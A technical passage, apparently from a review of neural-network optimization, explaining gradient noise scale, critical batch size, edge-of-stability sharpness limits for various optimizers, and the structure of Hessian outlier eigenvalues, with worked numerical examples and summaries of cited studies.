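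The table applies all these definitions to a training set of three examples with gradients (3, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 0), whose average is G = (1, 0).

| Statistic | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | ‖G‖ | 1 |
| Total variance | average of ‖gᵢ‖² − ‖G‖² | 3.33 |
| Noise scale | tr(Σ) / ‖G‖² | 3.33 |
| Coherence | ‖G‖² / average of ‖gᵢ‖² | 0.23 |
| Sign stiffness | average of sign(gᵢ·gⱼ) | −0.33 |
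| Cosine stiffness | average of gᵢ·gⱼ / (‖gᵢ‖‖gⱼ‖) | −0.40 |
| Confusion bound | smallest η ≥ 0 with gᵢ·gⱼ ≥ −η for all pairs | 3 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Gⱼ² / σⱼ² | 0.375 for the first parameter, 0 for the second |

Stiffness is negative because two of the three pairs conflict, but coherence is positive because it also compares each example with itself. These self-comparisons matter a great deal in small samples. A sample of 100 unrelated gradients of equal length has a coherence of about 0.01 instead of zero. If the true noise scale is 256, coherence computed directly from 100 examples is about three and a half times too high.

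### Separating signal from noise with two batch sizes

A standard method avoids this bias by comparing gradients from batches of two sizes. The average squared length of a mini-batch gradient is

‖G‖² + tr(Σ)/B,

because averaging B examples divides the variance by B. Two batch sizes give two equations, which one can solve for the two unknowns.

Suppose that the average squared norm is 5 for batches of 64 and 1.5 for batches of 512. Then

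- tr(Σ) = (5 − 1.5) / (1/64 − 1/512) = 256
- ‖G‖² = (512 × 1.5 − 64 × 5) / (512 − 64) = 1

and the noise scale is 256. Of the squared norm of 5 in the smaller batches, 4 is noise and only 1 comes from the true gradient.

Now suppose that, later in training, ‖G‖² falls from 1 to 0.25 while tr(Σ) stays at 256. The noise scale rises to 1,024. It would rise by the same amount if ‖G‖² stayed at 1 and tr(Σ) quadrupled. In the first case, the mean gradient has shrunk, perhaps because the network has learned most of what the examples have in common. In the second, gradients vary more from one example to the next. The noise scale cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers need to plot ‖G‖² and tr(Σ) separately.

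The gradient norm in ordinary training logs doesn't distinguish them either, because it is the norm of a mini-batch gradient, which includes the noise. In the first case, the norm of the true gradient halves, but the squared norm for batches of 64 falls only from 5 to 4.25, so the logged norm drops by 8%.

When several GPUs share a batch, each GPU's gradient serves as a small-batch gradient and the average across GPUs as the large-batch gradient, so the estimate needs almost no extra computation. Estimates from a single step are very noisy, and the estimate of ‖G‖² can even be negative, so researchers usually average both components over many steps before dividing one by the other. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (Gray, Tiwari and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which the estimate is most precise when the small batch is a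 single example, while the size of the large batch makes no difference for the same amount of data.

Averaging over time makes it harder to tell when a sudden change happened. A running average that keeps 99.5% of its old value at each update reflects roughly the last 200 measurements. With one measurement every five steps, that covers about 1,000 steps, half the time ResNet-20 took to become stable in Frankle and colleagues' experiments. Averaging many batches at a saved checkpoint, with the parameters frozen, is a better way to date a transition.

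### How the learning rate changes the noise scale

*OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest open collection of noise-scale measurements. It records the noise scale and both of its components for 433 training runs. The models are image classifiers, language models and image-generating diffusion models, with 11 million to 1 billion parameters.

Aach and colleagues raised the learning rate by factors of 8 and 16 while keeping the language model, data and batch size fixed, and the noise scale varied nearly tenfold. They attribute this to the optimizer being confined to a narrow region, where the noise scale is higher, when the learning rate is too small for the batch size. When they chose the best learning rate for each batch size, runs with similar final losses followed nearly the same path, even though their batch sizes differed by up to a factor of 16.

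Model size had little effect on the noise scale at equal training loss. Larger models reached higher noise scales mainly because they reached lower losses. A larger model that reaches a given noise scale earlier may therefore simply be learning faster. This suggests plotting the noise scale against the loss as well as the step number, and using other well-tuned runs as a baseline.

For their baseline, Aach and colleagues ran most settings with only one random seed, although a second seed gave almost the same noise scale for the image classifiers. They trained all the models with AdamW but measured the gradients before AdamW rescaled them. They also used a parameterization that makes the same learning rate suitable for networks of different widths, so the agreement between model sizes may be weaker in runs without it.

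The learning rate also affects the noise scale within a run. Gray and colleagues restarted a 111-million-parameter language model from the middle of training with different learning rates and batch sizes. A simple theory predicts that the noise scale is proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate. The noise scale rose when the learning rate fell, as predicted, but did not respond to the batch size as predicted. Most training schedules lower the learning rate gradually, so they can raise the noise scale without any transition.

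### Cheap estimates from normalization layers

Single-example gradients give the most precise estimates but can be slow to compute, because each example's gradient for an ordinary layer is a full matrix. A normalization layer brings its inputs to a standard scale, then multiplies each by a learned number and adds another. It has only two parameters per input, so its per-example gradients take much less computation. Gray and colleagues wrote a GPU routine that computes the per-example gradient norms of these layers during normal training without slowing it down.

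In Gray and colleagues' 111-million-parameter model, the noise scale of the whole network was about 1.4 times that of the normalization layers, and the two were highly correlated. The result also held in a 1.3-billion-parameter model, but a software error made the per-example norms in that model too small. The researchers later corrected the results by matching them to an estimate from several GPUs, so the larger model supports the shared trend but is not an independent check of the estimate's absolute value.

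A high correlation over a whole run is only moderate evidence that the estimate can detect transitions. The noise scale tends to rise throughout training, and two rising curves are highly correlated even if one has a brief bump that the other lacks. A change in a few attention heads might not show in the normalization layers. The estimate is suitable for continuous monitoring, with more detailed measurements by layer at checkpoints where the estimate shifts.

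### Noise scale and critical batch size

Researchers originally used the noise scale to predict the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches start to waste data. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly in the OLMo language models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They trained several copies of each checkpoint on 2 billion tokens per copy, using different batch sizes and adjusting the learning rates. They defined the critical batch size as the largest one that kept the loss within 0.01 of the losses from all smaller batches.

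The critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. In the smaller model, it passed 2,048 documents by 168 billion training tokens and 4,096 documents by 503 billion. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower than the critical batch size, and in the larger model it didn't follow a similar curve.

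Aach and colleagues also found that the simple noise scale underestimates the critical batch size for language and diffusion models, though by much less than Merrill and colleagues found, and that it overestimates it for image classifiers. The two studies disagree partly because they define the critical batch size differently. Aach and colleagues looked for the batch size at which training needs 20% more data to reach the same loss, while Merrill and colleagues allowed any batch size from which the loss recovers within 2 billion tokens. Unequal curvature probably contributes too, since the simple noise scale ignores the Hessian. The noise scale still describes the gradients correctly, but its absolute value poorly predicts how training responds to larger batches.

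The direct measurement takes too long to show when a rapid transition happens. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, so a single measurement over 2 billion tokens would span most of that period.

### Why gradient norms can rise late in training

The gradient norm often rises sharply near the end of long training runs, which looks like a late transition. In *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, Defazio (2025) traces much of this rise to weight decay and the learning-rate schedule. The norm more than doubled in his example, a language model with 120 million parameters.

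The explanation applies to layers directly followed by normalization. Doubling all the weights x of such a layer doesn't change the network's output, because the normalization removes the difference. The loss is therefore constant along the direction of x, and the gradient g is perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras' theorem, a gradient step then always lengthens the weight vector, while weight decay shortens it. With learning rate γ and weight decay λ, one step of SGD gives

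new ‖x‖² = (1 − λγ)²‖x‖² + γ²‖g‖².

The length stops changing when the two effects balance. Ignoring a very small term, this happens at

‖g‖ / ‖x‖ = √(2λ/γ).

With λ = 0.0001 and γ = 0.1, the balanced ratio is 0.045. If the schedule lowers the learning rate γ to 0.001, the balanced ratio rises to 0.45. The weights then shrink towards the new balance, and the gradient grows because halving the weights of a normalized layer doubles its gradient. A low learning rate also slows this shrinking, so the actual ratio lags behind the formula's value at the end of training.

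Defazio tested this by reducing weight decay in proportion to the learning rate, which keeps the balanced ratio constant. In the language model, this removed most of the rise in gradient norm in the second half of training and lowered the loss. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, it removed the rapid rise at the end but left a slow increase over the whole run, which the theory does not explain. The argument is also less exact for AdamW and for transformers, whose normalization layers do not directly follow every layer of weights.

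The gradient norm can grow without a falling learning rate. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) studies a training method that does not rely on the usual learning-rate schedule. The norm more than doubled during training with a weight decay of 0.05, but was more stable with 0.002.

The weight norm and the two components of the noise scale help identify this effect. If the weights of a normalized layer halve in length and nothing else changes, its ‖G‖² and tr(Σ) both quadruple, while its noise scale and coherence stay the same. The falling learning rate may still raise the noise scale separately. A run with corrected weight decay is a more direct test. If the rise in the gradient norm disappears in that run, the optimizer probably caused it.

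## How the optimizer sets sharpness

In many training runs, the learning rate alone predicts where sharpness will level off. A plateau in sharpness, or a climb from one plateau to another, can therefore come from the optimizer without any change in what the network computes. The exact level depends on the type of optimizer and the batch size.

### The stability limit

In the two-parameter valley, the sharpness set the highest stable learning rate. Conversely, a given learning rate η sets the highest stable sharpness. On any quadratic loss, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the eigenvalue, and this factor is at least −1 only if

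λ ≤ 2/η.

The limit on sharpness is therefore 200 at η = 0.01 and 400 at η = 0.005.

Momentum replaces the latest gradient with a running average of past ones, which raises the sharpness limit. At the limit, the parameters alternate between a and −a along the sharpest direction, so the gradient alternates between λa and −λa. These opposite gradients mostly cancel in an average that keeps a share β of its old value, leaving (1 − β)/(1 + β) of the gradient's size. For β = 0.9, that is 1/19, so the limit is 19 times higher, at 38/η. Some software adds each new gradient at full weight instead of multiplying it by 1 − β. The steps are then ten times longer, and the limit is 3.8/η.

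### Progressive sharpening

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that networks rarely train far below the limit at practical learning rates. They used the full training set at every step, which removes sampling noise. In one experiment, a small network learned 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, at a learning rate low enough to put the limit at 600. Under squared-error loss, the sharpness rose until the network reached 99% accuracy, apart from a brief dip at the start. In a VGG classifier trained with extremely small steps, sharpness rose from 6.3 to more than 2,200. Cohen and colleagues called this rise progressive sharpening and did not know why it happens. It was weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks.

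At ordinary learning rates, the sharpness stops rising at the limit. With η = 0.01, it reached the limit of 200, and the parameters began to oscillate along the sharpest direction with growing swings. The loss kept falling at first because the swings were tiny, then spiked about 215 steps later. The loss then came down again instead of diverging, and the run entered a regime called the edge of stability, in which the loss fell over long periods, with many short rises, while the sharpness stayed at or just above the limit.

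In another run, Cohen and colleagues trained at the edge with a limit of 200, then cut the learning rate at step 6,000, which raised the limit to 300. The sharpness immediately began to climb and stopped at 300. On a plot of sharpness alone, the long plateau, sudden climb and new plateau would look like a stage boundary, even though only the learning rate had changed.

Sharpness can also fall without a transition. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, it typically drops late in training because the loss curves less as predictions become more confident. With two classes, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. This derivative falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99.

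Progressive sharpening depends on the learning rate. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained three small image classifiers with ten optimizers (SGD and several forms of momentum) at learning rates from 10⁻⁷ upwards. They multiplied each learning rate by the factor by which the optimizer amplifies a constant gradient, which is 10 for the common form of momentum with β = 0.9. On this adjusted scale, all ten optimizers gave nearly the same final sharpness until each reached its own limit. At the lowest rates, sharpness ended below its initial value. Final sharpness increased with the learning rate at intermediate rates and was inversely proportional to the learning rate at high rates.

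A run therefore sharpened overall only if its sharpness started below its final level. If a network starts with a sharpness of 50, the sharpness can rise to 200 at η = 0.01, but at η = 0.1 the limit is 20, so it has to fall.

Lee and Lee also found that, at low learning rates, the sharpness curves of different runs coincided when plotted against the adjusted learning rate times the number of steps. Halving the learning rate then doubles the number of steps needed for the same rise in sharpness, so two runs may differ in timing only because their learning rates differ. The study covers only one data set and leaves out optimizers like Adam that rescale each parameter's update separately.

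### How training recovers from instability

A quadratic loss cannot explain why these runs recover, because its curvature is the same everywhere and the oscillation would grow forever. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, traced the recovery to the third-order term of the loss, which describes how the curvature changes from place to place. Let x be the displacement along the sharpest direction and S the sharpness. The oscillation adds about ½Sx² to the loss. Since S depends on the parameters, the gradient gains the extra term

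½x²∇S,

where ∇S is the direction in which sharpness increases fastest. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so this term moves the parameters towards lower sharpness. The result is a cycle:

1. Progressive sharpening raises S above 2/η.
2. The displacement x changes sign at every step and grows. With η = 0.01 and S = 202, each step multiplies it by −1.02, so it grows tenfold in about 116 steps.
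3. The extra term grows with x², which is a hundredfold over the same steps, until it outweighs progressive sharpening.
4. S falls below 2/η, the oscillation dies down, and sharpening resumes.

Sharpness therefore keeps rising and falling around the limit, and the loss can rise briefly in each cycle. Damian and colleagues regard the recovery as a general property of gradient descent, whereas progressive sharpening occurs only for some losses, such as those of neural networks.

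Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) later described the average effect of such oscillations with what they call a central flow. As Cai and colleagues summarize it, this is a differential equation for the time-averaged path of training. For a single oscillating direction, the extra term above shows what such an equation looks like. On average, the parameters move against

∇L + ½⟨x²⟩∇S,

where ⟨x²⟩ is the average squared displacement. If the sharpness stays at the limit, the two terms must have opposite effects on it, which gives

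⟨x²⟩ = −2(∇L·∇S) / ‖∇S‖².

The numerator of this fraction is the rate at which sharpness would increase during training without oscillation. At the edge of stability, a higher rate therefore produces a larger oscillation instead of a higher sharpness. As a result, a transition that would otherwise raise the sharpness may be hard to detect from sharpness measurements.

### Adam

Adam divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* that the limit then applies to the preconditioned sharpness. They first took the running averages from the middle of a run and trained a new network with those averages fixed. This amounts to gradient descent with momentum on rescaled parameters, so the limit is 38/η for the usual momentum setting, β₁ = 0.9. The preconditioned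 sharpness rose to this value and then stopped rising.

Ordinary Adam keeps updating its averages, so the argument holds only approximately. Its preconditioned sharpness still levelled off at the limit of 38/η in several image classifiers and over a wide range of learning rates, although it sometimes stayed below that limit when the learning rate was extremely small. The preconditioned sharpness of related optimizers such as AdamW and Adafactor levelled off near their own limits.

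Plain sharpness mostly stopped rising when Adam's running averages were held fixed, but it usually kept rising with ordinary Adam. When an oscillation enlarges the gradients of some parameters, their running averages grow and Adam shortens their steps. This lowers the preconditioned sharpness even if the loss is as sharp as before, so training can continue into sharper regions. The effect is most likely when the learning rate is low or when old gradients quickly lose weight in the averages. A steady rise in plain sharpness and a flat preconditioned sharpness are therefore both normal under Adam.

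*Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) studies Adam on quadratic losses to isolate the optimizer's contribution, and links Adam's regulation of curvature near the edge of stability to reversals of the gradient. A quadratic loss has a constant Hessian, so any change in preconditioned sharpness must come from Adam's running averages. In a real network, comparing plain and preconditioned sharpness at the same checkpoints helps separate changes in the loss from changes in the optimizer's state.

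### Noise from mini-batches

With mini-batches, the curvature differs from step to step because each batch has its own Hessian. Suppose that half of the batches have a curvature of 50 along some direction and the other half 150. The average is 100, so the full-batch rule would allow learning rates up to 0.02. But each step multiplies the average squared distance from the minimum by

average of (1 − ηλ)² = (1 − 100η)² + 2,500η²,

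where 2,500 is the variance of the curvature. This factor is below 1 only if η is below 0.016. At η = 0.016, training becomes unstable at an average curvature of 100, although 2/η is 125. Larger batches have less variance, which brings the limit closer to 2/η.

In real networks, Cohen and colleagues note, sharpness does not level off at any particular value under SGD, though high learning rates and small batches keep it lower. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, proposed a different quantity that does hover around 2/η:

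batch sharpness = average over batches of gᵀHg / ‖g‖².

Here g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the same batch. Batch sharpness is the curvature along SGD's next step, measured on the batch that determines that step. For plain SGD and a locally quadratic loss, it equals critical sharpness averaged over batches. Most of the experiments used SGD without momentum on small image data sets.

The table lists the limits for each optimizer, with values for η = 0.01 and, where momentum applies, β = 0.9. Nesterov momentum evaluates the gradient slightly ahead of the current parameters.

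| Optimizer | Quantity that the limit applies to | Limit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Sharpness | 2/η | 200 |
| Momentum, new gradients at full weight | Sharpness | (2 + 2β)/η | 380 |
| Nesterov momentum | Sharpness | (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η) | 136 |
| Adam, full batch | Preconditioned sharpness | (2 + 2β₁)/((1 − β₁)η) | 3,800 |
| SGD | Batch sharpness | about 2/η | 200 |

### Language-model pretraining

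Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers. In October 2026, Cai and colleagues reported a much larger test on language models, covering more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 pretraining runs. The runs used AdamW to train models with 43 to 787 million parameters, although most were of the smallest model.

Because batch noise shifts the limit by an unknown amount, Cai and colleagues did not simply compare the preconditioned sharpness with a formula. They simulated a short stretch of training from each checkpoint instead:

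1. They froze Adam's running averages and replaced the loss on each batch with its quadratic approximation at the checkpoint.
2. They added just enough positive curvature to cancel the most negative eigenvalue.
3. They ran AdamW on this simplified loss for 25 or 50 steps at several learning rates around the real one, using the same batches each time.
4. They recorded the lowest learning rate at which the parameters moved beyond a very large cut-off distance, and divided it by the real learning rate.

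A ratio between 0.9 and 1.1 counted as the edge of stability. A ratio of 1.3 means the learning rate could rise by about 30% before the simplified model became unstable.

Without the added curvature in step 2, the simulation would fail at any learning rate. Along a direction with eigenvalue −c, each step of gradient descent multiplies the displacement by 1 + ηc, which is always greater than 1. Real training remained stable despite directions of negative curvature. The negative curvature persisted throughout the runs, but its magnitude was usually less than a tenth of the largest positive curvature, a condition that Cai and colleagues call the edge of convexity. At the three lowest peak learning rates in their sweep of the larger models, 79 of 90 checkpoints met this condition and 54 were at the edge of stability.

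The small negative eigenvalues conflict with the spectra of Meterez and colleagues, in which the negative side was at least as large as the positive side. Differences in the data may partly explain this. Under Adam, a token that rarely appears in training has a very small running average, so the rescaling greatly amplifies its parameters. If the token then appears in the batch used to measure curvature, it can dominate the top eigenvalues. Cai and colleagues therefore used a small vocabulary and removed sequences with rare tokens from their measurement data. Without these precautions, a single rare token could produce a jump in preconditioned sharpness.

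The edge of stability disappeared when batches were small. With batches of 512 or 1,024 sequences, the 43-million-parameter model was close to the edge for most of training. With 256 sequences, it was near the edge only at the first few checkpoints, and from step 3,600 on, none of the tested learning rates made the simulation unstable. Across five data sets, the batch size at which the edge appeared correlated strongly with the critical batch size, but five is a small sample. Cai and colleagues also changed the learning rate, weight decay and one of Adam's averages along with the batch size, so the threshold does not reflect batch size alone.

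Large cuts in the learning rate had a similar effect. In runs with a peak rate of 0.002, Cai and colleagues cut the rate abruptly to 60%, 45% or 30%, and none of the later checkpoints was at the edge. After the cut to 60%, the median ratio was 1.3. It would have been about 1.67 if only the learning rate had changed, so curvature probably rose after the cut without reaching the new limit. After cuts to 70%, the outcome depended on the peak rate. Training was back at the edge at 26 of 36 checkpoints with a peak rate of 0.008, at 7 with 0.004, and at none with 0.0005. The quick return to the limit in full-batch gradient descent is therefore not a reliable guide to how language models behave.

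As the learning rate gradually decayed, the most negative Hessian eigenvalue also shrank in magnitude, from about −850 to between −56 and −540, and became smaller relative to the largest eigenvalue.

At very high learning rates, training went beyond the edge. With a peak rate of 0.04, the simulation became unstable at about a tenth of the real learning rate on average, and the final loss was worse. But going beyond the edge is not always harmful. The best peak rate for the 787-million-parameter model was 0.0025, one of a group of rates at which 44 of 50 checkpoints were beyond the edge. The highest peak rate at which training stayed near the edge fell with model size, from 0.01 at 104 million parameters to 0.00125 at 787 million, though the larger models also used larger batches.

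The simulation holds Adam's averages fixed, although they change during real training, and it follows only one sequence of batches. It tests whether a quadratic approximation would be stable at the current learning rate and does not directly measure what the network has learned.

### Muon

Language-model developers increasingly use Muon, an optimizer that changes the gradient more radically than Adam does. For each weight matrix, Muon sets the gradient's nonzero singular values, the scaling factors along its main directions, to approximately one, so weak directions get steps about as large as strong ones.

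*Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested which signs of the edge of stability remain under Muon. When gradient descent on a one-parameter quadratic reaches the stability limit, the sharpness equals 2/η, a step leaves the loss unchanged, and each update exactly reverses the previous one. Chen and colleagues measured these three conditions separately in a 130-million-parameter language model, mostly without the momentum that Muon normally uses.

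A version of sharpness adapted to Muon's steps approached 2/η. The curvature along the updates was much lower, but so was the curvature needed to cancel the improvement from a step, because mini-batch noise makes much of each update ineffective. As a result, the average step left the expected loss almost unchanged, although the loss still fell over longer periods. Consecutive updates did not reverse direction, and the median cosine between them was between −0.05 and −0.03 (exact reversal would give −1). With momentum, the median was 0.71, and the average step still left the expected loss almost unchanged. Alternating updates are therefore not a reliable sign of the edge of stability under Muon.

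The curvature also moved back toward balance after the learning rate changed. Chen and colleagues took the 130-million-parameter run at step 7,000 and continued it at half, the same and double the learning rate. Just after the change, the curvature was 50% too low for balance at the halved rate and 88% too high at the doubled rate. After 1,000 steps, these gaps had shrunk to 9% and 0.3%. The run with the doubled rate also finished with a lower validation loss, so a temporary rise in loss at the edge does not mean the learning rate is too high. Models with 1 billion parameters showed a similar balance, but Chen and colleagues did not repeat the experiments with different random seeds.

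### Telling the optimizer's effect from a transition

A plateau, oscillation or jump in sharpness that follows the learning rate is expected even if the network's computation hasn't changed. Multiplying the sharpness by the learning rate is a quick way to check whether the learning rate explains a shift. In the full-batch run of Cohen and colleagues, sharpness plateaued at about 200 with a learning rate of 2/200 and at about 300 with a learning rate of 2/300, so the product was about 2 both times. For full-batch Adam with β₁ = 0.9, the product of preconditioned sharpness and learning rate should stay near 38. If the sharpness shifts but the product soon returns to its old value, the learning rate is enough to explain the shift.

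If the product of learning rate and sharpness shifts while the learning rate, momentum and batch size stay fixed, the stability limit no longer explains the change by itself. More confident predictions or a change in batch noise might still explain it. The product is less useful below the edge of stability, where the limit doesn't keep the sharpness steady. A transition may be easier to see there, for example after a large cut in the learning rate, but the cut can also start a slow rise in sharpness. Comparing the run with one continued from the same checkpoint without the cut shows how much of the rise comes from the lower learning rate.

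## What the largest Hessian eigenvalues represent

The learning rate often limits how large the top Hessian eigenvalue can get, but the direction of its eigenvector in parameter space depends on the data and on how the network responds to them. The Hessian of a trained classifier typically has about as many outlier eigenvalues as there are classes, and almost all the others lie in a bulk near zero. An outlier that appears or grows may be a sign of learning, but it can also come from a few unusual examples, a change in the network's confidence or a drop in sampling noise.

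### Two sources of curvature

Suppose that a network has one output f per example and that the loss on each example is ℓ(f). Differentiating the average loss twice with respect to the parameters gives

H = average of ℓ″ ∇f∇fᵀ + average of ℓ′ ∇²f.

The first average is the Gauss-Newton term. The outer product ∇f∇fᵀ has one nonzero eigenvalue, whose eigenvector is the output gradient ∇f, so the term is large along directions that change the output on many examples at once. The second average, the residual term, comes from the curvature of the output. Its weight ℓ′ is close to zero on examples the network already fits, so the term tends to shrink during training.

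For squared error and cross-entropy, ℓ″ is never negative, so the Gauss-Newton term has no negative eigenvalues. Any negative curvature must therefore come from the residual term. The Hessian of a network with several outputs has the same two terms, but its Gauss-Newton term also contains products of different outputs' gradients.

### Why there are about as many outliers as classes

*Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018) studies a model simple enough to work out by hand. It has no hidden layers and one weight vector for each of two classes, θ₁ and θ₂. The examples of each class lie close to a mean, μ₁ or μ₂, and the two means are perpendicular unit vectors. The output is f = (θ₁ − θ₂)·x, so its gradient with respect to (θ₁, θ₂) is (x, −x). These gradients cluster around (μ₁, −μ₁) for the first class and (μ₂, −μ₂) for the second.

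If each example has 1,000 inputs, the model has 2,000 parameters. With all weights at zero, both classes get a probability of 0.5 and ℓ″ is 0.25. The residual term is zero because the output is linear in the parameters. Each cluster of gradients adds one eigenvalue of about 0.25. If the inputs scatter around their class mean with a standard deviation of 0.02, a large sample gives 998 more eigenvalues of about 0.0002. The last 1,000 are exactly zero, because adding the same vector to θ₁ and θ₂ doesn't change the output. The two outliers, one for each class mean, are therefore more than a thousand times larger than the bulk.

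With ten classes, the class means could produce 90 large eigenvalues, because each class has nine independent differences between outputs. Training makes ten of them dominate. If the model gives the correct class probability p and divides the rest equally among the other nine, each class adds one eigenvalue of p(1 − p)/9, for separating it from the others, and eight of (1 − p)/90, for separating the wrong answers from one another. At p = 0.1, when the model is guessing, all 90 equal 0.01. At p = 0.5, ten rise to 0.028 and the other 80 fall to 0.006. At p = 0.9, the ten are back at 0.01 and the others are at 0.001. An outlier can therefore grow as the network learns the classes and shrink again as it becomes confident.

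*Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (Papyan, 2020) describes a similar hierarchy in deep networks. Class means account for the outliers, averages over each pair of true and possible class account for a smaller group of eigenvalues between the outliers and the bulk, and variation around those averages produces the bulk.

Experiments that change the data and the network separately support this account. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Sagun, 2016) found that enlarging the network left the outliers unchanged and concentrated the bulk more tightly around zero. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (Sagun and Evci, 2017) reports that adding clusters to the data or making them harder to separate affected only the outliers.

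Gur-Ari and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, varying only the labels between experiments. With the original ten labels, the Hessian had ten outlier eigenvalues. With the same images labelled only as even or odd, it had two, even though the images still formed ten clusters. With the ten labels shuffled at random, so that the network could only memorize them, it had ten again. One outlier per class is therefore evidence that the network separates the labels on its training data, but not that it has learned anything that generalizes.

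A network can also learn well without outlier eigenvalues. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) saw large isolated eigenvalues appear quickly in image classifiers without batch normalization, which rescales each layer's inputs using batch averages. These eigenvalues were almost absent in networks that used batch normalization.

### When an outlier leaves the bulk

An outlier can appear suddenly without a sudden change in the network. *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023) treats the Hessian of a batch as a noisy version of an underlying structured matrix. In the simplest model of this kind, the structure contributes one eigenvalue of size s, and the noise alone produces a bulk that ends at 2σ. While s is below σ, the top eigenvalue stays at the edge of the bulk, and its eigenvector is almost unrelated to the structure. Once s exceeds σ, an outlier appears at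 s + σ²/s.

With σ = 1, the bulk ends at 2. A structure of size s = 0.9 produces no outlier, while one of size 1.5 produces an outlier at 2.17. Even if s rises smoothly from 0.9 to 1.5 over thousands of steps, the outlier separates from the bulk at the moment s passes 1. Reducing the noise can also make an outlier appear. If a larger batch halves σ, the bulk ends at 1 and the structure of size 0.9 produces an outlier at 1.18, although the network is the same.

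A simple check is to measure the curvature along the new outlier's eigenvector at earlier checkpoints, using a separate batch. A steady rise suggests a gradual change that crossed the noise threshold, while a jump is better evidence of a fast change. However, the eigenvector may have rotated during training, so low curvature at an earlier checkpoint doesn't prove that the structure was absent.

### Training without the sharpest directions

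Gur-Ari and colleagues suggested that learning might happen mostly in the few directions with the largest Hessian eigenvalues. They measured the share of the squared gradient that lies in the top subspace, which is spanned by the eigenvectors with the k largest eigenvalues in a problem with k classes. In three image classifiers, including a ResNet-18, this share started small and rose close to 1 early in training. After about 100 steps, the top subspace changed little, while the space spanned by the next ten eigenvectors kept changing.

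Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested whether training depends on the top subspace. They trained a fully connected network on digits, a convolutional network on photographs and a transformer on film-review sentences, each with at most 5,000 training examples. Once the gradient was well aligned with the top subspace, they continued training with modified updates. When they kept only the part of each update inside the top subspace, the loss stopped falling and slowly rose. The loss fell about as fast as in ordinary training when they removed that part instead. The convolutional network had reached only about 53% training accuracy when they switched to the modified updates, so the result was not just an effect of the end of training.

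The narrow valley L = 50x² + 0.5y² shows how most of the gradient can point in an unhelpful direction. At x = 0.01 and y = 0.2, the gradient is (1, 0.2), so 96% of its squared length lies along x, even though 80% of the remaining loss comes from y. Mini-batch noise keeps pushing the parameters a little way up the steep walls. Most of the gradient then brings them back down, and the small remainder moves them along the valley floor.

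An experiment that removed the noise supports this explanation. When Song and colleagues switched from mini-batches to the full training set, the alignment disappeared almost at once, and it returned when they switched back. At the edge of stability, the gradient aligned with the top subspace even without mini-batch noise, because the parameters were oscillating along the sharp directions. Updates restricted to that subspace again failed to lower the loss.

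Adam and momentum make even less of their progress in the sharp directions. For the transformer, Song and colleagues calculated an effective learning rate in each subspace by comparing the actual update with the gradient. Over the first 1,000 steps of full-batch Adam with momentum, at a nominal rate of 0.001, the effective rate averaged 0.0004 in the top subspace and 2.7 outside it.

The share of the gradient in the top subspace is a poor marker of learning because it can jump from near 0 to near 1 when the batch size changes or sharpness reaches the stability limit. The largest eigenvalues may still be useful, because curvature in the sharp directions can change as the network moves along flatter ones. Those changes would then be a by-product of learning in other directions. Song and colleagues' experiments show that the sharp directions contribute little to lowering the training loss, but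 the experiments used small networks and did not study generalization.

### Small groups of examples

When training examples conflict, the loss can be very sharp in a direction where the average gradient is almost zero. Suppose a classifier relies on blue sky to recognize aircraft, but its training set also contains photographs of birds against the sky. Increasing the weight on sky raises the "aircraft" output for both groups. This lowers the loss on the aircraft and raises it on the birds, so the two loss gradients largely cancel. In the Gauss-Newton term of the Hessian, however, the output gradients of both groups point the same way, and their outer products add up.

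*Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (Rosenfeld and Risteski, 2023) traces much of the instability in training to pairs of groups like these. As the network becomes more sensitive to the shared feature, small steps produce large changes in loss, first on one group and then on the other. An outlier eigenvalue can therefore grow because a feature has become more influential, even if the network hasn't found a better way to use it.

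A June 2026 experiment shows how few examples this can take. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks in 10,000 images. They tracked four groups of 50 images each:

- typical images
- images near the boundary between the classes
- typical images with the wrong label
- images moved far from their class average by adding a multiple of the difference between the two class averages.

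The gradient of the last group, only 0.5% of the data, became almost perfectly aligned with the top eigenvector as sharpness approached the stability limit. Kwag and colleagues then continued each run at either the same learning rate or half that rate. Halving the rate temporarily moved training away from the edge of stability. For the same product of learning rate and number of steps, the network at the edge improved faster on the displaced and mislabelled images and more slowly on the typical and boundary images. When the researchers instead moved each displaced image the same distance in a random direction, the alignment collapsed and the trade-off largely disappeared. This suggests that a group's members had to be unusual in the same way for the group to dominate the sharpest direction.

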